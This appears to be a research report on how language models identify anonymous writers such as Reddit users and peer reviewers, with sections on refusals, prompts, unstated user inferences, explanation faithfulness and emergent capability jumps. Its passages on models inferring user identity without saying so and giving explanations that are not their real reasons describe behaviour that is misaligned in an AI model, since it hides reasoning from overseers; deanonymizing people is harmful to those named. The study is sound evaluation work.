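Most researchers write about a narrow subject, so a model might name a paper's author just by naming someone known to work in the field. To test this, Desai and colleagues took 34 new papers on language processing that the AI-text detector Pangram had labelled as human-written. They gave Opus 5.5 part of the information about each paper and asked it to name one early-career and one senior researcher who work on the problem. The prompt made clear that the question was not who wrote the paper. They counted an answer as correct if it named any co-author.

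| What the model received | Question | Papers with a co-author named |
|---|---|---|
| Five keywords | Who works on this? | 12% |
| Title and abstract | Who works on this? | 53% |
| Full text | Who wrote this? | 76% |

Keywords were enough for only four of the 34 papers. A general idea of the topic therefore can't explain the result. The abstract was enough for 18, so quite specific knowledge of the field accounts for much of the model's success on papers. The full text added another eight.

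Those eight are not necessarily due to style, because the full text also contains citations, datasets and details of method, and the question was different. Even the middle row doesn't isolate topic knowledge, because an abstract shows the authors' prose as well as their topic.

The same test on peer reviews had a much clearer result. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer for 2.0% of the 789 public reviews that Pangram did not flag as AI-written when it worked from the title and abstract of the paper under review, and for 28.4% when it worked from the review itself. Many people are qualified to review a given paper, so the topic does little to identify the reviewer. Nearly all the evidence must be in the review, but that includes the reviewer's opinions and favourite references as well as their style.

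Self-citations are the most obvious references of this kind. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of the 106 public reviews that cited the reviewer's own work and for 17% of the reviews that did not. About a quarter of its correct answers came from reviews with a self-citation, so self-citations helped its score but were not the main reason for it.

The gap between 80% and 17% also overstates how much a self-citation helps a model identify the reviewer. People who cite their own papers have published papers, so the model is more likely to be able to identify them even without the citation. The reviews without self-citations also include most of those that Pangram flagged as AI-written, which models rarely attribute correctly. Excluding the flagged reviews raised Argon's accuracy on reviews without a self-citation from 12.5% to 24.6%.

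### What is left after rewriting

If models rely on style, rewording a text should make them less accurate. Desai and colleagues had Argon rewrite each text twice, telling it to make the author's style harder to identify while keeping the content. Opus 5.5 then named the author of the originals and the rewrites.

| Texts | Original | Rewritten | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributed reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% | 62% |
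| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 38% |
| Public reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% | 29% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.4% | 19% |
| Research papers | 34.7% | 31.4% | 10% |

Wording clearly matters, but on four of the five types of text, most of the accuracy remained after rewriting. Rewriting made almost no difference for papers, which fits the finding that the abstract alone often points to an author. Accuracy fell most for the contributed reviews, but only six people wrote those, so one or two of them could account for much of the drop. Well-known authors were hard to hide by rewriting. Among the 34 stories by writers that Opus 5.5 rated very familiar, it identified the writer of 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 after.

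These losses are only a rough measure of how much the models rely on style. Some stylistic habits, such as the order in which a writer makes points, probably survive rewriting. But rewriting can also drop a telling detail, and it can make a text look AI-written, which might discourage a model from naming anyone.

Models almost never identify the reviewer when an AI seems to have written the review. The six models that Desai and colleagues tested correctly named the reviewer for between 1% and 4% of the public reviews that Pangram labelled as AI. Fable 5.2 did so for 45% of the reviews labelled human, 24% of those labelled mixed and 3.5% of those labelled AI.

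Most of the accuracy gap between human and AI reviews must come from something other than the AI erasing the reviewer's style. Rewriting the public reviews lowered Opus 5.5's accuracy by less than a third, while accuracy is more than nine-tenths lower on AI reviews than on human ones. Reviewers who use AI heavily may be less well known, or the AI may have supplied the opinions as well as the sentences. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because the two groups of reviews have different authors. The low accuracy on AI reviews does show that models can't usually work out a reviewer's name from the subject of the review alone.

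### Training frequency and recall

The link between exposure in training and recall was well established before anyone tested it on authors. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of the questions with about ten such documents and more than 55% of those with 10,000.

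To find out whether the documents caused the difference, they trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to certain questions. Without those documents, accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many of them. They also estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters, several thousand times as many as BLOOM, to do well on questions about rare facts.

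That forecast now looks too pessimistic, at least for facts in Wikipedia. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) distinguishes between storing a fact and being able to recall it. It counts a fact as stored if a model can supply it when given the passage before it in the original article, and as recalled if the model can answer differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall about a quarter to a third.

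Models missed rare facts mainly because they failed to recall what they had stored. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and recalled 63% of those. For the most-visited pages, it had stored 99.5% and recalled 85% of those. Models also did worse when a question reversed the order of the source text, asking for the subject instead of the detail. This disadvantage disappeared when they could choose from a list of answers.

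Naming an author may be a similar problem, because the model has to get from the prose to the name. That would help explain why Fable 5.2 did much better on the ICML reviews when it had a list of reviewers, although the list also ruled out everyone who wasn't on it.

If recall is the bottleneck, a new model could name more people without having read anything more by them. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) also found that reasoning before answering helps models recall stored facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards right answers, can teach models to do this better. But even an obscure Wikipedia page is probably better represented in training data than someone who has left 50 comments on Reddit, and the model may have stored nothing about such a person to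 recall.

Model size still matters too. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for academic references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. The quality of the answers followed an S-shaped curve:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters in the model, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation across 16 open models.

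On such a curve, the same improvement in a model raises quality most for topics where quality is near 50%. If a larger model adds 1 to the sum in the brackets, quality rises from 5% to 12% for a topic that started at −3, from 38% to 62% for one that started at −0.5, and from 88% to 95% for one that started at 2.

On stories, Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5 was 4 points for authors with no Goodreads profile, 29 points for those with 1,000 to 9,999 ratings, and 9 points for those with 10,000 or more. On Reddit, its lead was largest for the most active users, but Opus 5.5 had named the author of only 36% of their comments correctly, which left plenty of room to improve. The comparison is loose because Fable 5.2 also ran at a higher reasoning effort and Anthropic hasn't said how large either model is.

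### Recognition from surface cues

A model can appear to recognize a style when it is following a much cruder cue. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) showed models two short programs that solved the same problem and asked each model which one it had written. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Author of the other program | Picked its own program | Its own program was longer |
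|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | 83.9% | 89% |
| GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | 81.9% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | 31.5% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 | 30.5% | 6% |

Most of the models seem to have assumed that the longer and better documented program was theirs, so the first two rows are not good evidence that they know their own work. Across all 14 pairings, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the model's own program was the longer one. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than chance against GPT-5, whose programs were usually longer.

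Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments and other documentation and gave the variables neutral names, without changing how the programs worked. GPT-5's accuracy against Grok fell from 81.9% to 45.2%. A simple classifier trained on the same stripped programs could still tell the two authors apart 94% of the time, so the code contained plenty of evidence about who wrote it that GPT-5 did not use.

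Models can also detect a real difference and draw the wrong conclusion. When GPT-5.3-Codex was shown one program by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by a Gemini model, it correctly identified the Claude program only 7.8% of the time. The Gemini programs nearly always contained documentation, and the Claude ones almost never did. GPT-5.3-Codex may have associated documentation with Claude because other Claude models document their code heavily.

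Length can't explain how Fable 5.2 names reviewers. Even if length divided the 3,342 ICML reviewers into eight equal groups, it would supply only 3 of the 11.7 bits needed to identify one. The experiment also used mostly smaller models and AI-written programs, most of them under 20 lines long. The experiment is more relevant to tests with two candidates, where a single crude cue can produce a high score. Such tests should report how well a simple rule, such as "choose the longer text", does on the same pairs.

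### Writers the model has never met

Open-world tests can't measure how well a model reads the style of a completely unfamiliar writer, because a model can't produce a name it has never seen. Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on the Reddit comments. It was right all five times for 93% of the comments by users it rated most familiar, but for only 0.4% of those by users it rated completely unfamiliar.

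Journalists found a similar divide when they tried Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the writer Kelsey Piper reports that the model recognized her from unpublished drafts, including schoolwork and pieces in genres she had never published in. The model had apparently learned something about her style that carries across genres, since topic alone is unlikely to explain these results. But Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that the model could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names.

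To test whether a model can identify writers it doesn't already know, researchers have to give it samples of their writing. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review of the field, describes a method that used Llama 3 70B to choose among ten authors, given one sample of each author's writing. The method was right about 85% of the time on film reviews and blog posts, while random guessing would be right 10% of the time. A related method for computer code was right about two-thirds of the time with hundreds of candidates.

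These scores may partly reflect subject matter. Bloggers tend to write about the same subjects repeatedly, and *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) describes how authorship systems often learn to associate a writer with a topic instead of a style. GPT-4-turbo did poorly on the *Guardian* pairs that Wen and colleagues chose to rule out topic as a clue.

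Imitation tests offer some indirect evidence about newer models. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six models samples of individual people's product reviews and asked for new reviews in the same style. Most did poorly. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best, but it had copied whole phrases and sentences from the samples. A model might still recognize a style that it can't reproduce.

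No published study seems to have tested the strongest current models on matching texts by unfamiliar writers with the topic held constant. It is therefore unclear how much of Fable 5.2's lead over earlier models comes from reading style better and how much from familiarity with more writers.

Attribute inference doesn't have this problem, because it requires no prior information about the writer. GPT-4 did well on the Twitter users in the PAN test, and probably few of them were well known. Results like this don't isolate style either, since a mention of a husband or a hook turn is content, but they do measure how much a model can infer about an unfamiliar writer. Progress on one task is therefore weak evidence of progress on the other. Fable 5.2 correctly named nearly twice as many Reddit users from their comments as Opus 5.5 did, but it might be no better at guessing the age of someone who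 had never posted before.

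## What a model can infer and what it says

A test counts the correct answers a model gives, which may be fewer than it could give. A model might recognize a writer but decline to name them, or it might need more time to think than the test allows. This gap depends on elicitation, meaning the prompt, settings and effort researchers use to get a model to show what it can do. Nobody can observe a model's full ability directly, so the best result anyone has obtained from it is only a minimum estimate of that ability.

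Example – A more forthcoming successor

If a model can work out who wrote 40 out of 100 texts but refuses to answer half the time, it scores 20%. If its successor can identify the same 40 writers but refuses only a tenth of the time, the score rises to 36%, even though the ability has not changed.

### Refusals

How a person connects to a model can affect how often it refuses. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when they used Claude Code, and for 14 when they used the API, the direct connection that software developers build on. Their main results come from the API.

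They then gave the model 500 of the comments by each route, with two prompts. One was a bare question about who wrote the comment. The other was the study's full prompt, which asks for detailed observations and tells the model to give its best answer even when unsure.

| Prompt and route | Comments for which it named someone | Correct names | Correct, of all 500 | Correct, of the names given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
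| Bare question, Claude Code | 34 | 22 | 4% | 65% |
| Full prompt, Claude Code | 291 | 145 | 29% | 50% |
| Bare question, API | 296 | 157 | 31% | 53% |
| Full prompt, API | 480 | 181 | 36% | 38% |

The same model's score on one set of comments ranged from 22 to 181 correct. It refused more often when run through Claude Code. It is unclear why, because the researchers had replaced Claude Code's own instructions with theirs, turned off its tools and removed the account's email address.

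The last two columns give nearly opposite rankings. A model that names only the people it is most sure of will look very accurate if researchers leave out its refusals. Desai and colleagues leave refusals out of their main scores, but this hardly affects the Reddit results because Fable 5.2 refused only about 1% of the comments through the API.

The model could have named the writer correctly in many of the cases where it refused. It gave 262 more names in response to the bare question through the API than in Claude Code, and about half of the additional names were right. When it refused to answer that question in Claude Code, it nearly always cited the harm of naming the wrong person and very rarely mentioned privacy. When it gave no name through the API, it usually said that it could not tell who the writer was, and these replies were mainly about people it rated as unfamiliar.

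Desai and colleagues told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publication, and suggest that developers could make models refuse such requests more often. If developers do this, scores for naming authors could fall while the underlying ability continues to grow.

### Prompts

A prompt can also change how well a model understands the question. Desai and colleagues tested this with four prompts on a related task, using about 5,500 documents. GPT-6.1 Sol judged whether a person or an AI had come up with the ideas in each document and, separately, which of them had written the prose.

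| Prompt | Correct about ideas | Human ideas wrongly credited to AI | Correct about prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 85.0% | 22.9% | 88.3% |
| Definitions added | 92.0% | 11.3% | 88.8% |
| Structured reasoning added | 96.6% | 3.4% | 88.5% |
| Ideas and prose judged together | 97.0% | 2.2% | 89.8% |

The whole 12-point gain on ideas came from the prompt, and defining the terms accounted for more than half of it. The bare question caused the most trouble on texts in which an AI had put a person's ideas into words. GPT-6.1 Sol was right about the ideas in 64% of those texts with the bare question and 97% with the final prompt. With the bare question, the model was probably answering something slightly different from what the researchers meant to ask.

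Accuracy on prose barely changed, so researchers can't correct for the prompt by adding a fixed number of points. The prompt also had little effect on naming authors once refusals were rare. Through the API, the full prompt mostly led Fable 5.2 to guess wrongly where it had named no one in response to the bare question. It named someone for 184 more Reddit comments, but only 24 more answers were right. On 500 public peer reviews, it gave 148 more names but only six more right answers.

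### Reasoning effort

More reasoning helps most when a model is slightly familiar with a writer. Desai and colleagues ran three models at several effort levels on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts, and grouped the accounts by each model's familiarity rating. The table shows how often Fable 5.2 named the right account.

| Familiarity | Low effort | Medium | High | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
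| Unfamiliar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7.7% |
| A little familiar | 8.0% | 6.7% | 18.0% | 38.2% |
| Moderately familiar | 69.7% | 71.9% | 71.1% | 84.9% |
| Very familiar | 88.1% | 89.5% | 90.1% | 89.0% |

The rise from 8% to 38% is large but imprecise, because only 19 of the slightly familiar accounts had valid answers at both the lowest and highest settings. The comparison was also run through Claude Code, where refusals are common and may have affected which comments counted.

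On accounts very familiar to the model, accuracy rose from 76% to 88% for Opus 5.5 and from 71% to 82% for Gemini 4 Argon. It stayed flat only for Fable 5.2, which was already close to 90%.

In the main comparison, Fable 5.2 ran at high effort and Opus 5.5 at medium, but this difference probably explains little of Fable 5.2's 14-point lead on Reddit comments. On accounts that each model had at least a little knowledge of, going from medium to high effort added less than one point for either model. Going from high to maximum effort added about 13 points for Opus 5.5, so if a study ran an older model at medium and a newer one at maximum, the effect of the setting could look like a large advance.

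### Account information

A model can also score too high because the software around it reveals who the user is. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues explain in *User awareness in frontier models* that Claude Code includes a logged-in user's email address in the text it sends to the model. The model may also find the user's name in folder names, settings or saved notes. People who test a model on their own writing may therefore be giving it the answer, as in the early run where Claude Code quoted the account holder's email address.

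To keep account information from influencing the result, Piper tested an unpublished draft in a private session, on a friend's computer and through the API. Claude named Piper each time. A reader who repeated the test at first got other names, and realized that most came from a list of writers in the reader's own saved preferences. After the reader deleted the list, Claude consistently named Piper. Account information can therefore lower a score as well as raise it.

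Another reader suggested that Claude guesses Piper because Piper is known for asking models to identify authors. The request itself would then be a clue, even on a different computer. This might explain a few correct guesses about well-known testers, but it can't explain how Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for more than half of the ICML reviews, which came from thousands of people.

A model that knows who the user is can also answer differently when the user's identity is irrelevant to the task. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude models 280 user identities and compared the models' behaviour on tasks such as grading a reply. When the user was a well-known figure in AI, Claude Sonnet 5 was on average 1.4 points less confident that it would do what it had said it would do. This average effect is small, but the effect was much larger for a few individuals. AI researchers who test models from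 their own accounts may get slightly different results from everyone else.

### Estimates that models do not state

The models in that study rarely mentioned recognizing the user. In the main experiment, Zhong and colleagues found such a mention in the available reasoning for 118 of 14,066 trials, or 0.8%. They also compared 24 models using the identity of one well-known researcher. GLM-4.6 mentioned the user in 64% of its reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so less than 3% of the time. The newer models' answers still changed with the user's identity, so counting mentions alone would make them seem worse at recognizing the user than older models.

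Researchers can look for estimates that a model does not state by examining its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They often use a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict an attribute from these numbers. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) reports that probes worked about as well when users implied a demographic attribute as when they stated it, and that the information persisted for at least five turns of conversation. However, the implied cues included phrases such as "as a mother", which require only one easy inference.

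A probe can show that a model contains information about the user, but not that the model uses it. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use this information by measuring how a user's attributes changed the model's internal estimate of them, and how changes in that estimate affected its output. They found a causal effect in every model they tested. Researchers have also proposed a dashboard next to the chat that shows users the model's estimates about them.

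In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder, a program that reads a model's activations and reports what the model has inferred about its user. The decoder was more accurate than asking the model directly. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a similar system that accurately recovered user attributes and also revealed when a model had used a hint without disclosing it.

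A model's unstated guesses can be wrong. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) investigated this using one model that translates activations into ordinary text and another that tries to reconstruct the activations from that text. In one conversation, the translations suggested that Opus 4.6 was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The user had mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. They traced the problem to training data with prompts that had been translated into English and replies that had not.

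The translations can contain false details, such as the name of a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several neighbouring points in the text. All of these methods need access to a model's internal workings, so outside researchers can't use them on Fable 5.2. Most of this evidence also concerns attributes such as gender and occupation, and is of little help in determining whether a model that refuses to name an author has inferred a name.

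### Base models and chat models

Some people who experiment with language models believe that base models recognize authors better than chat models do. A plausible reason is that base models learn to continue documents, many of which include their author's name, while later training may make chat models refuse to name authors more often or become less able to identify them.

The evidence can be thin. In one informal comparison, the pseudonymous blogger dynomight asked ten chat models who wrote an unpublished post. Kimi K2 and Claude Opus 4.5 correctly named dynomight, and five of the other eight guessed the blogger Scott Alexander. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B then produced dynomight's name with several extra i's, a spelling that once appeared on the blog's subscription form.

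The test covered only one post by one author, and the base model received a different prompt from the chat models. Two of the ten chat models named the author correctly, so a base model no better than they were would still have a one-in-five chance of success. When dynomight repeated the question and ruled out Scott Alexander, Kimi K2 no longer gave the right name, so even the chat models' results were unstable.

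A proper test would compare the base and chat versions of the same model on many authors, with several attempts at each text and the best available prompt for each version. The comparison by dynomight does none of this, and neither does janus's experiment, which tested the base version of GPT-4 but no chat model. The most accurate models in the study by Desai and colleagues are all chat models, and outsiders can't compare them with their base versions.

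### Whether explanations give the real reasons

Piper thinks that models name an author first and make up the reasons afterwards. Claude's explanation for one correct guess was that effective altruists famously love the film Piper had reviewed, which Piper doubts. ChatGPT's explanation for attributing a college application essay to Piper was that its writer would clearly go on to explain complex policy ideas for a living.

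Desai and colleagues found that the factual claims in models' explanations were usually true. They collected 20,000 explanations from four models, not including Fable 5.2, for their guesses about ICML reviews. Gemini 4 Argon extracted 8,448 claims about the outside world and checked 5,477 of them using Google Search. Of the claims it could assess, it marked 95.9% as supported. Some of the claims Argon checked were its own. Most of the explanations' content couldn't be checked this way because it described the review or speculated about the reviewer.

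Both findings can be right, because a true statement need not be the cause of a guess.

Example – A true reason that made no difference

A model names a reviewer and gives as its reason that the review cites research on bird migration, a subject the reviewer has published on. A search confirms the publications. But when someone deletes the citation and asks again, the model gives the same name. The explanation is true, but the model doesn't need the citation to reach its answer.

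A model can also make true claims in favor of a wrong guess. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named the right reviewer only 5.4% of the time but made about a quarter of the 8,448 claims. If it also made a quarter of the claims that Argon assessed, at least 83% of its claims were supported, even if every unsupported claim was its own. Unless nearly all of its claims came from its few correct answers, most were true but given as evidence for the wrong person.

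Researchers can test whether a model's stated reason affects its answer by changing the detail it cites and seeing whether the answer changes. When asked to tell human writing from AI writing, Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date too early for AI. Desai and colleagues took 190 documents that mentioned a year and changed every year to 2026. Opus 5.5 changed no more of its verdicts than when they reran the unaltered documents. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed 30 of its verdicts about ideas, compared with 11 on a repeat run, so the dates did influence that model.

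The prompt in this study asked for observations before the verdict, so the explanations were written first. Adding structured reasoning to the prompt made GPT-6.1 Sol more accurate about ideas, so writing out the evidence can affect the answer. But a model may have chosen an answer before it starts to explain. When Opus 4.6 wrote a rhyming couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of the final word, "rabbit", in its activations before it began the second line. Changing those activations to suggest "mouse" changed the rhyme about half the time.

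An explanation can help someone judge an answer even if it doesn't give the real reason for that answer. Fable 5.2 was more often right about ICML reviewers when its explanation discussed references to earlier research or the reviewer's technical reasoning. It was less often right when its explanation discussed the review's form or layout (a correlation of −0.36). Perhaps it falls back on these general features when it finds nothing more distinctive.

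## Smooth growth and jumps defined

In the tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right user for nearly twice as many Reddit comments as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier. Two scores aren't enough to tell whether that was a jump, meaning a gain between successive models that is much larger than expected from the earlier trend and the measurement error. To identify a jump, a researcher needs the scores of several earlier models, the margin of error on each, and a choice of what to plot the scores against.

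### Measuring a jump

One way to measure a jump is to divide the unexpected part of the gain by the uncertainty:

size of jump = (new score − score predicted by the trend) ÷ √(prediction error² + measurement error²)

Prediction error is how far forecasts based on the trend typically miss. Measurement error is how much the score would typically vary with a different sample of texts. A result near 1 is ordinary and a result above 3 is hard to explain by chance, but the cutoff between them is a convention.

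Example – The same gain on two tests

Three successive models name 10%, 14% and 18% of the authors in a test, so a straight line predicts 22% for the fourth. The fourth model scores 35%, 13 points higher. If forecasts from the trend are typically off by 3 points and the test has 1,000 texts, the measurement error is 1.5 points and the jump is 3.9 times the combined error. If the test has only 50 texts, the measurement error is 6.7 points and the jump is 1.8 times the combined error, which could easily be luck.

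In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used a simpler formula from earlier research. It divides the difference between the highest and lowest scores by the typical size of the change from one model to the next. Scores of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 give a result of 4, and scores of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 30 give 28. The formula ignores measurement error and the distance between models, so a high result only suggests a jump.

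### The choice of axis

The same scores can change smoothly when plotted against one variable and abruptly when plotted against another. In an invented series, a developer releases a model every six months, and the score rises by 5 points each time training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) doubles.

| Model | Release | Compute (first model = 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
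| A | Month 0 | 1 | 10% |
| B | Month 6 | 2 | 15% |
| C | Month 12 | 4 | 20% |
| D | Month 18 | 8 | 25% |
| E | Month 24 | 128 | 45% |

Plotted against release date, the score rises by 5 points per release up to model D, then by 20 points at model E. Plotted against the number of doublings in compute, all five scores lie on a straight line, because model E used four doublings more compute than model D. If model E had instead reached 45% through a better training method, with no more compute than model D, the score would also jump when plotted against compute.

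Researchers commonly use four axes, and each has its own problems:

- Release date is public, but it is a loose guide to ability. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a curve based on release date accounted for only about half the variation in models' general capability.
- Training compute is often secret. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found no estimate of it for 19 of 27 closed systems, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample.
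- Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. It depends on the training text and on how the developer splits text into tokens, so two developers' figures aren't directly comparable.
- A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score. It shows whether an ability is growing faster than general ability, but it depends on which benchmarks go into it.

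Desai and colleagues found that, across 61 models, accuracy at telling human from AI ideas and prose had a correlation of 0.94 with the Epoch Capabilities Index. This leaves limited room for jumps in that ability, but the ability to name individuals might follow a different curve.

### The case for real jumps

The modern dispute began with Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

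1. On some tasks, models score no better than chance across a wide range of sizes.
2. Beyond a certain size, models score well above chance.
3. The flat scores of the smaller models contain no trend that would reveal where the rise will begin.
4. So people can't predict some abilities of larger models by extrapolating the scores of smaller ones.

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples of jumps. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, could barely do three-digit addition and subtraction until it reached 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 billion to 280 billion did much better.

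A flat trend can mislead experts. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that a different design might be needed. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design and several times as much compute.

Wei and colleagues point out that better training data can lower the model size at which an ability appears. They also note that no single measure captures scale. For example, Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as Gopher but was trained with a similar amount of compute.

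In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore plotted scores against pretraining loss. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same collection of text and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight datasets, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which covered exams and mathematical word problems, scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. At a loss of 2.2, a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about nine equally likely tokens.

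A loss threshold implies a size threshold. When the amount of training text is fixed, loss falls towards a minimum L∞ as the number of parameters N grows:

loss = L∞ + (N₀ ÷ N)^α

Here N₀ and α are constants that researchers estimate from data. An ability that appears at loss η therefore requires at least this many parameters:

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

If α is 0.3, an ability whose threshold is half as far above the minimum loss requires a model about ten times as large.

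Studies of much smaller models provide related evidence. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), models of different sizes acquired an ability after different amounts of training but at about the same loss. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers, so the smaller models really do lack the ability.

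The results of Du and colleagues support premise 1, but scores rose gradually above the threshold rather than leaping at it. This bend in the curve looks like a jump only if one model falls just short of the threshold and the next goes well past it. A bend is still hard to forecast, because the flat part of the curve shows no sign of it.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many apparent jumps come from how researchers score answers. A model's chance of getting each token right usually rises smoothly with size, but many tests give credit only if every token is right. If an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, its accuracy is about p to the power L. As p rises, accuracy stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. A small test makes the rise look even more sudden because very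 low accuracy shows up as zero.

Example – Four steps to a name

Suppose a model must get four steps right to name an author: the field, the narrower subject, the few people who write about it, and which of them writes in this style. It gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others.

| Probability of getting each step right | Probability of naming the author | Gain |
|---|---|---|
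| 0.3 | 0.8% | |
| 0.5 | 6% | 5 points |
| 0.7 | 24% | 18 points |
| 0.9 | 66% | 42 points |

Every step improves by the same amount from one row to the next, but the last improvement adds about eight times as much to the score as the first. On a test of 50 texts, the model in the first row would have about a two-in-three chance of scoring zero, and its developers might conclude that it could not name authors at all.

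Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in several ways:

- They rescored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems by counting how many digits were wrong. The apparent jump became a smooth improvement, although the answers were the same.
- They kept the all-or-nothing scoring but used many more problems. Even the smaller models turned out to do better than chance.
- They examined claimed jumps in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% appeared under just two scoring methods, one that required an exact match and one that gave credit only if the model's top choice was correct.
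- They took tasks on which LaMDA had seemed to jump and scored the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. The jumps disappeared.

The four steps in the example are unlikely to be independent. A model that mistakes the field will probably get the later steps wrong too, and it may identify a famous writer from their prose in a single step. Schaeffer and colleagues also say that tokens aren't strictly independent, though the formula fitted their results well enough.

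Researchers should look for a finer measure before calling a rise a jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends replacing exact-match scores with continuous ones where possible, separating easy items from hard ones, and varying the prompts. For author identification, a finer measure might be the probability a model assigns to the right name, or that name's rank among its guesses. Either could improve for years while top-1 accuracy stayed near zero.

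### What matters to the person named

An anonymous reviewer is identified only if the model gets all four steps right. When its accuracy on each step improves from 0.7 to 0.9, the chance of identification rises from 24% to 66%. That is a large increase in risk for the reviewer, who has little reason to care whether the model's underlying score rose smoothly.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears abruptly on an all-or-nothing score but smoothly on a finer one. For author identification, the answer depends on the purpose, because all-or-nothing scores are the right way to measure harm but finer scores are better for predicting it. A forecaster needs both, along with a tested formula for converting one into the other.

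Evidence also suggests that scoring doesn't explain every jump. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought Schaeffer and colleagues' work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. Du and colleagues found the same flat stretch followed by a rise when they measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, the choice of measure explains some reported cases. But researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and in models' internal representations during training.

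### Luck in training

Two models of the same size, trained on the same data, can differ in what they learn. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models to add numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting values and the order of their data. When tested on longer numbers than those in training, the models at many sizes fell into two clusters, one that did well and one that failed. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump even though the probability of success had changed only a little.

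The researchers found a similar pattern in a real language model. They reset part of Qwen2.5 with different random values 80 times and trained each copy on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter version split into two groups. One scored near zero because it failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. Every copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored around 25% or higher. The split in the smaller version remained when the researchers used a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause it.

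*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) similarly reports that, within single training runs, abilities appeared suddenly and at unpredictable points, when a model learned which earlier words to attend to. The study covered five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters, with ten sets of starting values for each.

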